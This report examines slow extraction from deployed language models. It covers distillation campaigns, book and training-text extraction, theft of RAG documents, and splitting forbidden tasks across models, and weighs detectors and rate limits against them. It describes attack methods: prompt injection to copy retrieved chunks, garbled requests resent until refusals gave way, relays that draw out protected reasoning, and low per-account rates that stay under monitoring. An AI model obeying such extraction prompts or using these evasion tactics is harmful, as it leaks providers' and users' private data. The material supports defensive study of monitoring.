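# Detecting slow data extraction from deployed language models: audit trails, anomaly detection and content filters

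## What is slow extraction, and why do checks on single messages miss it?

Slow extraction, also called sequential-query exfiltration, means taking protected information or capability from a language model through many queries, each of which looks acceptable. When a model is deployed, outsiders can question it, but the provider keeps its weights (the numbers it learned in training) on its own servers. Users get only answers, but a person who asks enough questions can use those answers to collect things that the provider or its customers meant to keep to themselves. "Slow" refers to the number of steps, which a well-funded operator can finish in days.

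### Who sees the traffic

How much anyone can detect depends first on how the queries reach the model. With a chat account, the provider has the user's sign-up details, payment method and network address, along with every question and answer. With an application programming interface, or API, a customer's software can send thousands of queries an hour. The provider still receives all the text, but if the customer has built a product on the model, the provider may not know who that product's users are. Customers can also rent a model through a cloud platform, in which case the platform, rather than the provider, may know who is paying.

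Resellers also make it harder to tell who is using a model. In a joint advisory on how Chinese companies extract capabilities from American models, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe aggregators that automatically obscure details about the user, a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and premium subscriptions shared by whole teams. A proxy of this kind, or relay, forwards real users' requests to another company's model and may keep the answers. Its operator can identify the users, but the model's provider sees only the relay's accounts. According to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, proxy operators often save these exchanges without the users' knowledge, and unauthorised labs buy them as training material. An honest user's questions can therefore become part of an extraction campaign. Because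 no single party sees all the activity, the agencies advise providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see.

A company assistant, by contrast, usually relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches the company's documents for passages related to the question and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes an answer from both. The company can log all of this. An outside model provider receives the question and the passages, though probably not the name of the employee who asked. The person asking sees the least of the three. *LeakDojo* (2026), a study of leaks from such systems, assumes an attacker who can only send queries and read final answers, for a limited number of rounds, without knowing how the system works inside.

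### What an extractor can take

Capability is the best-funded target of extraction. It is copied through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from an industry body, counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside a company or under a permissive licence. Adversarial distillation often breaks the provider's terms of use, and the copier typically has only the outputs to work with. The copy's quality depends partly on how many outputs the copier can gather, so campaigns grow large. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported over 16 million exchanges by three laboratories. Companies have spent heavily on guarding their weights against theft, and CNAS (2026), a Washington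 think tank, points out that distillation bypasses those defences.

The most valuable output is often the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Providers hide, summarise or encrypt this text, which is then called protected reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* gives two reasons for withholding it: it can reveal information the final answer leaves out, and it helps others reproduce the model's abilities.

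Models also memorise some of their training text and can repeat it word for word. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes two attacks by Nasr and colleagues that recovered proprietary training data on a large scale through restricted public interfaces. In this kind of extraction, a single answer may already contain a whole leaked passage, and the slow part is collecting many of them.

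Private documents and hidden instructions are a third target. Hidden instructions are the text that an operator places before every conversation to set the model's behaviour, and some companies regard theirs as a trade secret. Documents can leak even without an attacker. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) describes a medical assistant that is asked a common question about the side effects of radiation therapy and includes identifiable details of a patient in its reply. A deliberate attacker keeps asking questions until they have extracted all the documents or someone notices.

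The last target is an answer that the model would refuse to give in full. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with two models, a strong one that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that never refuses but knows too little to do the task alone. The attacker splits the task into harmless-looking parts, gives those to the strong model and has the weak one assemble the replies. GPT-5 answered about 1% of harmful questions when asked directly, but 48% of the parts. In the paper's example from practice, people seeking remote jobs under false identities asked for cover letters and for help with interview questions, as any job seeker might.

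### Ten questions to a company assistant

Take an invented drinks maker with plants at Alden and Carrow. Its board has decided to close Alden, and the board paper is off limits to ordinary staff. An employee asks the assistant whether Alden is going to close. The assistant declines. Over the next three weeks the same employee asks this:

| Question | Answer | Who asks this on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
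| When does the lease on the Alden plant end? | 30 June | Facilities staff |
| Has anyone asked the landlord to renew it? | No request on file | Facilities staff |
| When is Alden's autumn maintenance? | No date; Carrow's is in October | Engineers |
| Where will the new bottling line go? | Carrow, in May | Buyers |
| How fast is it? | 12,000 bottles an hour | Buyers |
| How fast is the line at Alden? | 12,000 bottles an hour | Production planners |
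| Which plants are hiring operators? | Carrow, 40 posts | Anyone with a friend out of work |
| Which plant supplies northern customers in July? | Carrow; until June, Alden | Sales staff |
| How long must the company consult before collective redundancies? | 90 days | Union representatives |
| When is the next all-staff meeting at Alden? | 1 April, with the chief executive | Staff at Alden |

Alden closes on 30 June, Carrow takes over its production, and the staff will hear on 1 April, exactly 90 days before the closure. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in document-connected assistants, traces leaks to outside exposure, failures of internal access control, or both. In this example, the plan leaked even though the access rule on the board paper worked and the assistant never opened the paper for this employee.

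*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls a privacy harm compositional when every step is lawful by itself, every step is necessary, and the chain as a whole carries information out of the setting where someone shared it, with a real effect on that person. In its everyday example, someone tells a friend something in confidence, the friend mentions it at a dinner, and a guest tells the person's employer. The harm would not happen if the friend kept quiet. The Alden questions fit this definition only partly, because they overlap. The lease and the July deliveries both point to the end of June, so an assistant that refused either question would still give the date away by answering the other. This overlap arguably makes slow extraction harder to interrupt than gossip.

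The number of answers the employee needs depends on what they already suspect. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies a different channel, the web searches that a research assistant makes while working on company documents, but its grades of leakage also apply here. At the lowest grade, an observer can guess what the assistant is researching. At a higher grade, the observer can answer a private question when given one, and at the highest, they can state true private facts without being given a question. An employee who has heard a rumour about Alden may need three of the ten answers to confirm it. Dividing the documents among several assistants doesn't help much either. In the experiments of *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), each assistant held only a harmless table, such as one matching ID numbers to names or to products, but a questioner who combined their replies could infer private attributes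 that no assistant had disclosed.

### Why the single message is the wrong place to look

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines direct harm formally. A conversation with messages c₁ to c_t contains direct harm if

∃ i ≤ t, ∃ h ∈ H : c_i ⊨ h

The condition is met when at least one message by itself realises some harmful intent h from H, the set of all harmful intents. A check on single messages can test only for this, and none of the ten questions meets the condition. In the benchmark's harder cases, every other request is harmless and unrelated to the task, which dilutes the evidence further. H is also unknowable in advance, according to the benchmark. For example, the drinks maker could hardly have listed every plan it might later want to keep secret.

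A more sophisticated check does not solve this problem if its only input is the current message. It must still return the same result for the lease question regardless of who asks it or what they asked before, so a check strict enough to stop the extractor also stops the facilities manager.

The same ambiguity exists for every target. The Frontier Model Forum warns that each distillation method it lists also has benign uses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for careful data analysis. Nobody would object to a single such prompt, but the campaign was revealed by repetition, as hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow ability.

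### The record, the pattern and the single message

Defenders have three kinds of tool. A content filter is a rule or a classifier (a program trained to sort texts into classes) that blocks or edits an individual query or answer based on its content. In the Alden case, a filter could well stop the direct question. An anomaly detector is a test that flags activity that differs from a reference for normal traffic. It might flag an employee who asks about leases, purchasing, hiring and deliveries but keeps returning to one plant. An audit trail is a stored record of who sent which query, when, and what the model returned. It doesn't prevent extraction by itself, but after the plan reaches a newspaper, an investigator can use it to work out who could have pieced the plan together.

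The detector needs some form of record. Brown and colleagues call a defence "stateful" when it analyses a stored history of one user's queries and answers, and they assume that this history is tied to a stable account. That assumption fails if an extractor spreads the ten questions over ten accounts. The defender then needs linkage, which means using payment, network, device or content evidence to connect separate accounts to one operator. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* similarly separates protecting individual requests and responses from investigating coordinated campaigns.

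Most detectors that work on meaning begin with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so two differently worded questions about the Alden lease would lie close together. The detector then takes a traffic window, the batch of queries it judges together, and measures whether the embeddings of the whole batch are unusual. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) uses windows of 1,500 queries, which can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. Its detector flagged 59% of windows in which 5% of the queries, about 75, were for extraction, and 0.3% of windows that held only legitimate queries.

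Those two percentages are a detection rate, the share of real extraction cases that a detector flags, and a false-positive rate, the share of legitimate cases that it flags. Neither depends on how common extraction is. That third quantity is the base rate, the share of all cases that really are extraction. With invented counts for one week:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction accounts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
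| Legitimate accounts | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All accounts | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%, and the base rate is 100 out of 10,000, also 1%. Even with these rates, more than half of the flagged accounts (99 of 179) are legitimate.

A rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what it counts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) compared a monitor with memory across conversations to one that judged each conversation alone, in simulated traffic with 100 times as many harmless conversations as attacking ones. The monitor with memory caught 85.0% of campaigns, while the other caught 68.3%. But the monitor with memory also flagged 4.30% of harmless conversations, and a conversation is a much smaller unit than a campaign. If these false flags were spread evenly across customers,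 someone who held 100 harmless conversations in a month could expect about four.

Anyone deciding whether to run such monitoring therefore needs to find out how much slow extraction it can detect and of which kind, how many legitimate users it will flag or block, and how much of everyone's conversations the provider must store, link and read.

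## How much can be assembled from answers that each look harmless?

In published experiments, researchers have recovered most of a novel from a commercial model with about 50 requests, and nearly all of a private store of 1,000 passages with a little over 4,000 requests. These results are limited evidence for defenders, though, because newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and some of the requests did not look harmless at all.

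### Memorised text

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 pieces of training text from gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, for $200 in query fees. They called a string extractable if someone without access to the training data could find a prompt that made the model output it word for word. OpenAI kept its training data secret, so the team compared the model's output with nine terabytes of public web text. They accepted only matches of at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 38 English words.

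In ordinary use the model emitted almost no training text. The team found a strange prompt that made it drop its chatbot style and emit training text 150 times as often. The prompt didn't work on any other commercial model they tried, and it looked nothing like a normal question. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much training text a model has memorized than of how much harmless-looking queries can extract.

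The same team tested nine open models, whose training data anyone can search. When each model generated a billion tokens, between 0.16% and 1.4% of those tokens belonged to memorised passages. The number of distinct passages kept rising almost in proportion to the output, even after several hundred billion tokens. Early yield was a poor guide to the total. Pythia-1.4B at first produced more memorised text than the larger GPT-Neo 6B, but its yield slowed sooner. A provider that runs only a short test on its own model could easily underestimate how much a persistent attacker would eventually extract.

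Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied only a short passage from the start of each book, so everything else they recovered came from the model. Their measure is the share of the book that the model reproduced nearly word for word:

recall = m / |B|

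Here |B| is the number of words in the book, and m counts matching words that appear in the right order and in stretches of at least 100 words. Shorter matches could be coincidence and score nothing. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs went like this:

| Model | Attempts before it complied | Follow-up requests | Cost of follow-ups | Share of book recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
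| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 1 | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% |

Newer models have replaced all four. The researchers warn against using these figures to rank the models, because they tuned the settings separately for each one. Most of Claude's cost came from input, which totaled about 29 million tokens compared with 118,000 tokens of output, because each request included the conversation so far.

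Extracting *Harry Potter* for $120 has little practical use, and the result doesn't apply to every text a model has seen. The team mostly picked books that earlier work had found heavily memorised by another model, Llama 3.1 70B. Even so, most runs recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of four books but only 0.1% of *Catch-22*. A novel published in July 2025, after the training data of all four models ended, yielded nothing, as expected if the recovered text comes from memory. An obscure document that appeared once in the training data is probably much safer than a famous novel.

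Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a plain request for the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team sent automated, garbled variations of the request until they complied. These variations made up 5,179 of the 5,210 requests to GPT-4.1, and a provider that counts refusals or near-duplicates per account should notice them. The follow-up requests to continue the text are much harder to pick out, because writers often ask models to do the same.

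GPT-4.1 also sometimes granted a request it had refused a few minutes earlier, and a more persistent version of the experiment recovered more text from it. The team notified the four providers in September 2025. When the 90-day disclosure period ended in December, the method still worked on some systems.

### Private documents

A document store is much smaller than a training set, so an extractor has a realistic chance of copying all of it. Company assistants hold their documents as short passages, called chunks, and retrieve only a few for each question. *Scalable Data Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, an early study of this kind of extraction, used prompt injection (slipping instructions into the text a model reads) to make assistants repeat the retrieved chunks word for word. Larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones.

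Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues (2024), in *Pirates of the RAG*, measured how much text an automated version of this can extract. They built three assistants on small open models that newer ones have since replaced, and gave each a store of 1,000 chunks. Their program tracked which topics still produced new chunks and gradually abandoned those that produced only repeats. They compared it with RAG-Thief, an earlier attack that works outwards from each stolen passage by guessing what comes before and after it.

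| Assistant | *Pirates*, after 300 attempts | *Pirates*, run until it stopped | RAG-Thief, run until it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 56.2% | 95.8% after 4,305 | 71.0% after 1,420 |
| Children's education | 20.1% | 78.8% after 9,805 | 30.9% after 353 |
| Chemistry and medicine research | 27.4% | 88.8% after 8,155 | 13.6% after 242 |

The percentages are shares of the store, and a chunk counts as leaked if the stolen version matches enough of its wording. One attempt could take up to four queries, so the true query counts may be several times higher.

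The returns fall off steeply. Against the medical assistant, the first 300 attempts retrieved about 560 chunks, or nearly two each. The next 4,000 or so retrieved about 400, roughly one for every ten attempts. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) reports the same slowdown for stores that hold images as well as text. In its runs of 2,500 queries, the first 500 queries found 273 to 356 new items and the last 500 found 50 to 131. No run retrieved everything in its store. An extractor who needs only half the documents can therefore stop after a small fraction of the queries needed for all of them.

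All the attacks in the table include an instruction to reveal the retrieved text, and a filter can look for that. The attack in *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses no such instruction. The attacker knows only the assistant's general subject and asks questions that any user might ask. A program chooses each new question based on earlier answers, avoiding subjects that the store doesn't cover or that the program has already explored. With a set of input filters on, three older attacks, including RAG-Thief and that of Di Maio and colleagues, extracted nothing. The harmless-looking questions got useful answers from a medical assistant 92% of the time, the same rate as with the filters off.

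The headline measure in this work is easy to misread. Wang and colleagues define extraction efficiency as

efficiency = U / (k × N)

where N is the number of questions, k is the number of documents the assistant consults for each one, and U is the number of different documents it consulted in all the questions it answered. A score of 1 would mean that every question brought up entirely new documents. With filters on, 256 questions scored 0.88 on the medical store and 0.56 on a store of facts about Pokémon. On a set of legal contracts, probably the closest of the five test stores to a company's own files, the score was 0.58.

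The introduction to *Silent Leaks* describes a similar score as extracting over 91% of the text chunks, but the score doesn't measure the share of the store that was extracted. If the assistant consults four documents per question, as it did in the paper's question-answering tests, 256 questions can retrieve at most 1,024 documents. A score of 0.88 then means about 900 different medical documents. The full medical dataset has 112,000 entries, so if all of them were in the store, the attacker reached less than 1%. The Pokémon dataset has about 1,270 entries, and the same arithmetic gives about 570 documents, or 45%.

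An answer can also draw on a document without revealing it. The answers mostly paraphrased the originals and shared little wording with them. Only part of what the extractor obtained was private, because much of it was general knowledge. When the researchers asked the model the same questions without its document store, the answers about medicine still scored 0.58 for similarity in meaning to the stored documents, compared with 0.71 when the store was connected.

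The extracted part can still be valuable. The researchers built a copy of the medical assistant from the answers they had collected and asked it to name conditions from lists of symptoms. The copy was right 38% of the time, compared with 41% for the original and between 5% and 17% for copies built by the three older methods. The copy of the Pokémon assistant did less well: after 512 questions, it got 43% of multiple-choice questions right, while the original scored 94% in a similar test. The method also worked on BBC articles from June 2025, which were too recent for the model to have memorised, so the method does draw on the store.

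An extractor may not need a clever program. Questions that a language model brainstormed, with no strategy for finding new material, scored 0.45 on the medical store, about half the full method's score. An ordinary heavy user could presumably also see a good part of a small store without meaning to, so it will be hard to tell extractors from heavy users by coverage alone.

Software can also separate the private facts in an assistant's answers from general knowledge. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* compares the assistant's answers with those of a standard model that lacks the documents, and trains a classifier on the differences. In tests within a single subject area, the classifier identified the private passages with over 90% accuracy.

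Papers on newer attacks claim further gains, though often with drawbacks. *ALDEN* (2026) reports better results than earlier methods, but it needs a dedicated graphics processor to produce each query, and its tests included no defences. These claims are hard to compare because every team uses its own stores, models and measures. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tries to fix this by running attacks and defences under common settings.

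Nearly all of this work measures how much of a store an attacker can collect, regardless of what it contains. The employee asking about the Alden plant wanted one fact and got it in ten questions. The counts in these experiments probably greatly understate the risk to a company worried about a single secret.

### Forbidden tasks in parts

Splitting a forbidden task takes even fewer queries, because the attacker doesn't have to build up a collection of answers. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied the same kind of two-model attack as Brown and colleagues. The attack used a strong model for the hard but innocent parts of a task and a weak model for the easy but malicious parts. Together, the models produced vulnerable code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone.

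The strong model can contribute without ever producing a harmful answer, so its provider would find nothing wrong by testing it on its own. Jones and colleagues conclude that safety testing has to cover combinations of models. A provider can test combinations before release, but afterwards it sees only its own model's part of the work.

The approach kept working on models newer and stronger than those of 2024. GPT-5 answered 48% of the parts in the 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues. GPT-5 now has successors, so the exact rate is out of date, but a part that looks harmless gives a newer model no more reason to refuse.

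The number of requests depends on how many parts the task has. If the strong model answers 48% of requests, and the attacker can reword a refused part with the same chance of success each time, a ten-part task takes about 21 requests on average (10 ÷ 0.48). This is only an illustration, since the model will refuse some parts more often than others, but it suggests that one task takes dozens of requests, while emptying a document store took thousands.

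### How slowly an extractor can go

An extractor who needs Q queries and sends r of them a day from one account finishes in Q ÷ r days. Monitoring limits r, because an account that suddenly sends far more queries than similar accounts stands out. The defender has no such control over Q, which depends mainly on the target. When Q is small, the extractor can keep r ordinary and still finish in a reasonable time.

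Running at full speed, the attack in *Silent Leaks* asked the Pokémon store 256 questions in 87 minutes, about one every 20 seconds, which anyone monitoring the query rate would notice. At ten questions a day, the same questions would take less than four weeks and look like they came from a curious employee. They would also fill only about a sixth of one 1,500-query window in the detector by Liu and colleagues.

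Attackers also have limited time. A newspaper has no use for the date of the Alden closure once the staff have heard it, and a company's documents change while someone is copying them. Models can become unavailable too. The book experiment used a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, and by late November Ahmed and colleagues could no longer find the model in Anthropic's chat application, so a campaign through that application had nine months at most. At ten requests a day, the 5,210 requests that produced one chapter from GPT-4.1 would take well over a year. An attacker with only nine months would have to send requests faster, use more accounts or give up.

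Copying a model's abilities takes the most queries. One account sending 1,000 queries a day would need about 44 years for the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three laboratories. Anyone extracting on that scale has to use many accounts, while one is often enough to extract a novel, a modest document store or a forbidden answer.

The table below applies the same arithmetic to the experiments in this section. Ten queries a day is an easy pace for a person, 100 is heavy use, and 1,000 almost certainly comes from software. The book figures include the failed opening attempts. The figures for the two longest document runs are based on one query per attempt, so those runs could take up to four times as long. Days are rounded up, and "replaced" marks models that have newer successors.

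| Target | Model tested | Queries | Days at 10 a day | Days at 100 a day | Days at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forbidden task in ten parts (illustration) | GPT-5 (replaced) | about 21 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% of a novel | Grok 3 (replaced) | 53 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 77% of the same novel | Gemini 2.5 Pro (replaced) | 172 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| About 900 medical documents, in paraphrase | Llama 3.1 8B (replaced) | 256 | 26 | 3 | 1 |
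| 273 to 356 items from a store with images | Gemini and others, 2026 | 500 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| 96% of the same novel | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (replaced) | 738 | 74 | 8 | 1 |
| 96% of a 1,000-chunk medical store | Llama 3.1 8B (replaced) | 4,305 | 431 | 44 | 5 |
| 4% of the same novel | GPT-4.1 (replaced) | 5,210 | 521 | 53 | 6 |
| 79% of a 1,000-chunk educational store | Phi-3.5 mini (replaced) | 9,805 | 981 | 99 | 10 |

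## What did the extraction campaigns reported in 2026 look like?

The largest extraction campaign that Anthropic has measured sent Claude more than 151 million requests between May and July 2026. In a July campaign against OpenAI's models, each account sent about two suspicious requests a day. Both campaigns targeted protected reasoning, but they would have looked very different to a monitoring team.

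The table below lists the campaigns for which a company has published numbers. Most come from Anthropic's reports of February and September. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes a campaign against Google's Gemini model, and *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures. The names in the table are the companies that the targets blamed.

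| Campaign | Period | Requests | Accounts | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax (February report) | not published | over 13 million | not published | Coding and tool use |
| Moonshot (February report) | not published | over 3.4 million | hundreds | Tool use, coding, vision; later, reasoning |
| DeepSeek (February report) | not published | over 150,000 | not published | Reasoning, grading of answers |
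| Unnamed, against Google | not published | over 100,000 | not published | Reasoning in languages other than English |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | Training data built from its own users' sessions |
| Alibaba | May–July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May–July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one relay | Reasoning |
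| Zhipu | 17 days, June–July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation | Reasoning, cyber skills |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not published | Reasoning |
| Against OpenAI, partly Moonshot | 1–28 July | 16,000 on 24 and 25 July | 4,000 on those two days; 15,000 by 28 July | Protected reasoning |

The three campaigns in Anthropic's February report used about 24,000 accounts in total and averaged roughly 670 requests per account. Anthropic did not publish how long the campaigns lasted, so outsiders cannot calculate a daily rate.

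Anthropic's September figures add up to about 190 million requests, nearly twelve times the February total. Some of that increase may come from better detection, since the company strengthened its classifiers during the year. The totals also include requests made for purposes other than collecting answers. Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai outside China, used most of its requests to clean up text it had already extracted. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that this accusation covered 22 April to 5 June, which overlaps with the September figure, so adding the two would count some requests twice.

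### What gave the campaigns away

The plainest sign was repeated text. Every request from Alibaba's software contained the same prompt, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Once someone at Anthropic noticed it, an exact text search would presumably have found the other requests. The campaign against Gemini also relied on a telltale instruction, about which language the model should reason in. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that Google's systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. But an operator could have a language model reword the prompt for each request, and the data-analysis prompt in Anthropic's February report already came in many variations.

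Other campaigns stood out for the kind of work they requested. In the February report, DeepSeek's accounts had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, which produces the feedback needed for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its better answers). They also asked it to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers and to replace politically sensitive questions with ones that would pass Chinese censorship. Xiaomi had Claude write both sides of conversations between a developer and a model. According to Semafor, OpenAI told Congress in February that it looks for similar signs, using machine learning and human reviewers to find users who score its models' answers, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Many honest developers also grade answers and generate test data, so those two signs probably need support from other evidence.

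One laboratory, which Anthropic does not name, first sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for drawing out Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A monitoring team might find the trial easier to spot than the campaign, because few ordinary users make thousands of failed attempts at the same thing, but a team that reviews only successful extractions would miss the trial.

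Timing helped too. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Thousands of unrelated accounts seldom switch to a new model on the same day. Anthropic also found that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. Most of Xiaomi's requests began as a free trial of its own model was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect developers' sessions, which it then replayed to Claude.

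Evidence from the accounts pointed to particular companies. DeepSeek's accounts in the February report shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, as if a program were spreading the load between them. Anthropic traced some of them to individual researchers through request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request. The metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Moonshot used several types of account and routes of access, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

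By the summer the accounts were better disguised. Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home internet connections. When Anthropic banned the pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. In the earlier campaigns, according to Just Security, new accounts also replaced banned ones, within hours. Some accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well as Alibaba, because several laboratories used the same proxy services. Linking two accounts to one proxy therefore doesn't show that one laboratory controls both.

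Relayed traffic must have been harder still to recognise from its text, because real customers wrote it. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. Most of the 5,380 accounts it used appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. DeepSeek relayed requests more selectively, choosing customers who used certain outside coding tools. Claude returns a reference to its protected reasoning instead of the full text, so both companies took that reference into a new session and got Claude to write the reasoning out. The operators of the campaign against OpenAI did much the same with encrypted reasoning, according to Johnson. The original conversations on their own would have looked like people asking for help with their work.

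Some extraction leaves the provider even less evidence. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a relay that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built the service to collect training material. In both cases, the provider can at best notice that someone is reselling access.

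### How little each account needs to send

Dividing the requests by the number of accounts and days gives an average rate:

requests per account per day = R / (A × D)

where R is the number of requests, A the number of accounts and D the number of days.

| Traffic | Requests | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
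| Alibaba, May–July average | 151 million | 3,500 | 92 | about 470 |
| Zhipu, cleaning extracted reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot's relay | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | under 6 |
| OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

These figures are rough. The Alibaba average assumes that the company ran 3,500 accounts throughout, but Anthropic gives that number only for the peak. The formula also treats every account as active for the whole period, although operators rotate accounts and lose some to bans. If each account in Moonshot's relay had worked for only one of the ten days, the rate would have been about 56 requests a day. For OpenAI, the same assumption raises the rate only from two to four. OpenAI counted only requests that fitted the extraction pattern, so the same accounts may have sent other traffic.

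Going by these averages, a limit of 500 requests per account per day would have stopped some of Alibaba's traffic on the peak day but little on a typical one. A limit of 100 would also have affected Zhipu, and a limit of 10 would have affected Xiaomi too. Moonshot's relay and the accounts at OpenAI would have stayed below even that limit, though an average can hide a few much busier accounts. No single limit could stop the low-volume campaigns without also blocking ordinary customers, many of whom send far more than ten requests a day.

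Limiting each account's daily requests makes a large campaign more expensive. To send 3 million requests a day, Alibaba would need 6,000 accounts under a limit of 500 requests per account, 30,000 under a limit of 100, and 300,000 under a limit of 10. In February, Anthropic described a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction with unrelated customer requests. So 30,000 accounts looks achievable for a well-funded laboratory, but 300,000 would be much harder.

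The low rates are also why a provider has to judge many accounts together. Four requests from one OpenAI user in two days would be easy to overlook, even if one seemed odd, but sixteen thousand that fit the same pattern are much harder to explain as coincidence. OpenAI saw the first low-level activity on 1 July and said it had fully disrupted the operation by 28 July, so the operators had about four weeks. The number of suspicious users nearly quadrupled between 25 and 28 July.

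### What the security agencies told companies to watch for

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of large-scale distillation since at least late 2024. The agencies say that these companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of requests, and that the Chinese government likely knew. They consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek took from American models.

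According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3, and Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. StepFun, which does not appear in Anthropic's two reports, allegedly copied from Claude and GPT models to improve its Step 4 model's coding skills. MiniMax is also accused of trying to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, that it was a MiniMax product.

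The advisory describes operators who expect to be caught. They spread requests over several providers and routes, and their software switches automatically to another route when one is blocked. They also test the quality of the answers for signs that a provider has tampered with them. This testing could weaken one of the agencies' recommendations, that providers subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation.

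For detection, the agencies recommend looking for anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, and they name three signs in particular:

- An account's usage is out of proportion to its subscription. A team of developers who share one premium subscription would probably show up this way.
- A new account uses its maximum allowance immediately. Most people take some time to find uses for a model, while an operator replacing a banned account already has a queue of requests.
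- Traffic runs at the scale of a large business. This is most suspicious when the account supposedly belongs to an individual.

All three signs concern heavy use. They suit accounts like Alibaba's, with hundreds of requests a day, but would help little with an account that sends two. They can also flag honest customers, since a company that moves its product from another provider may well start at full volume. Counting usage across a group of accounts would make the signs more useful against campaigns that keep each account's usage low, but the provider would first have to work out which accounts belong together.

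### Who was behind the campaigns

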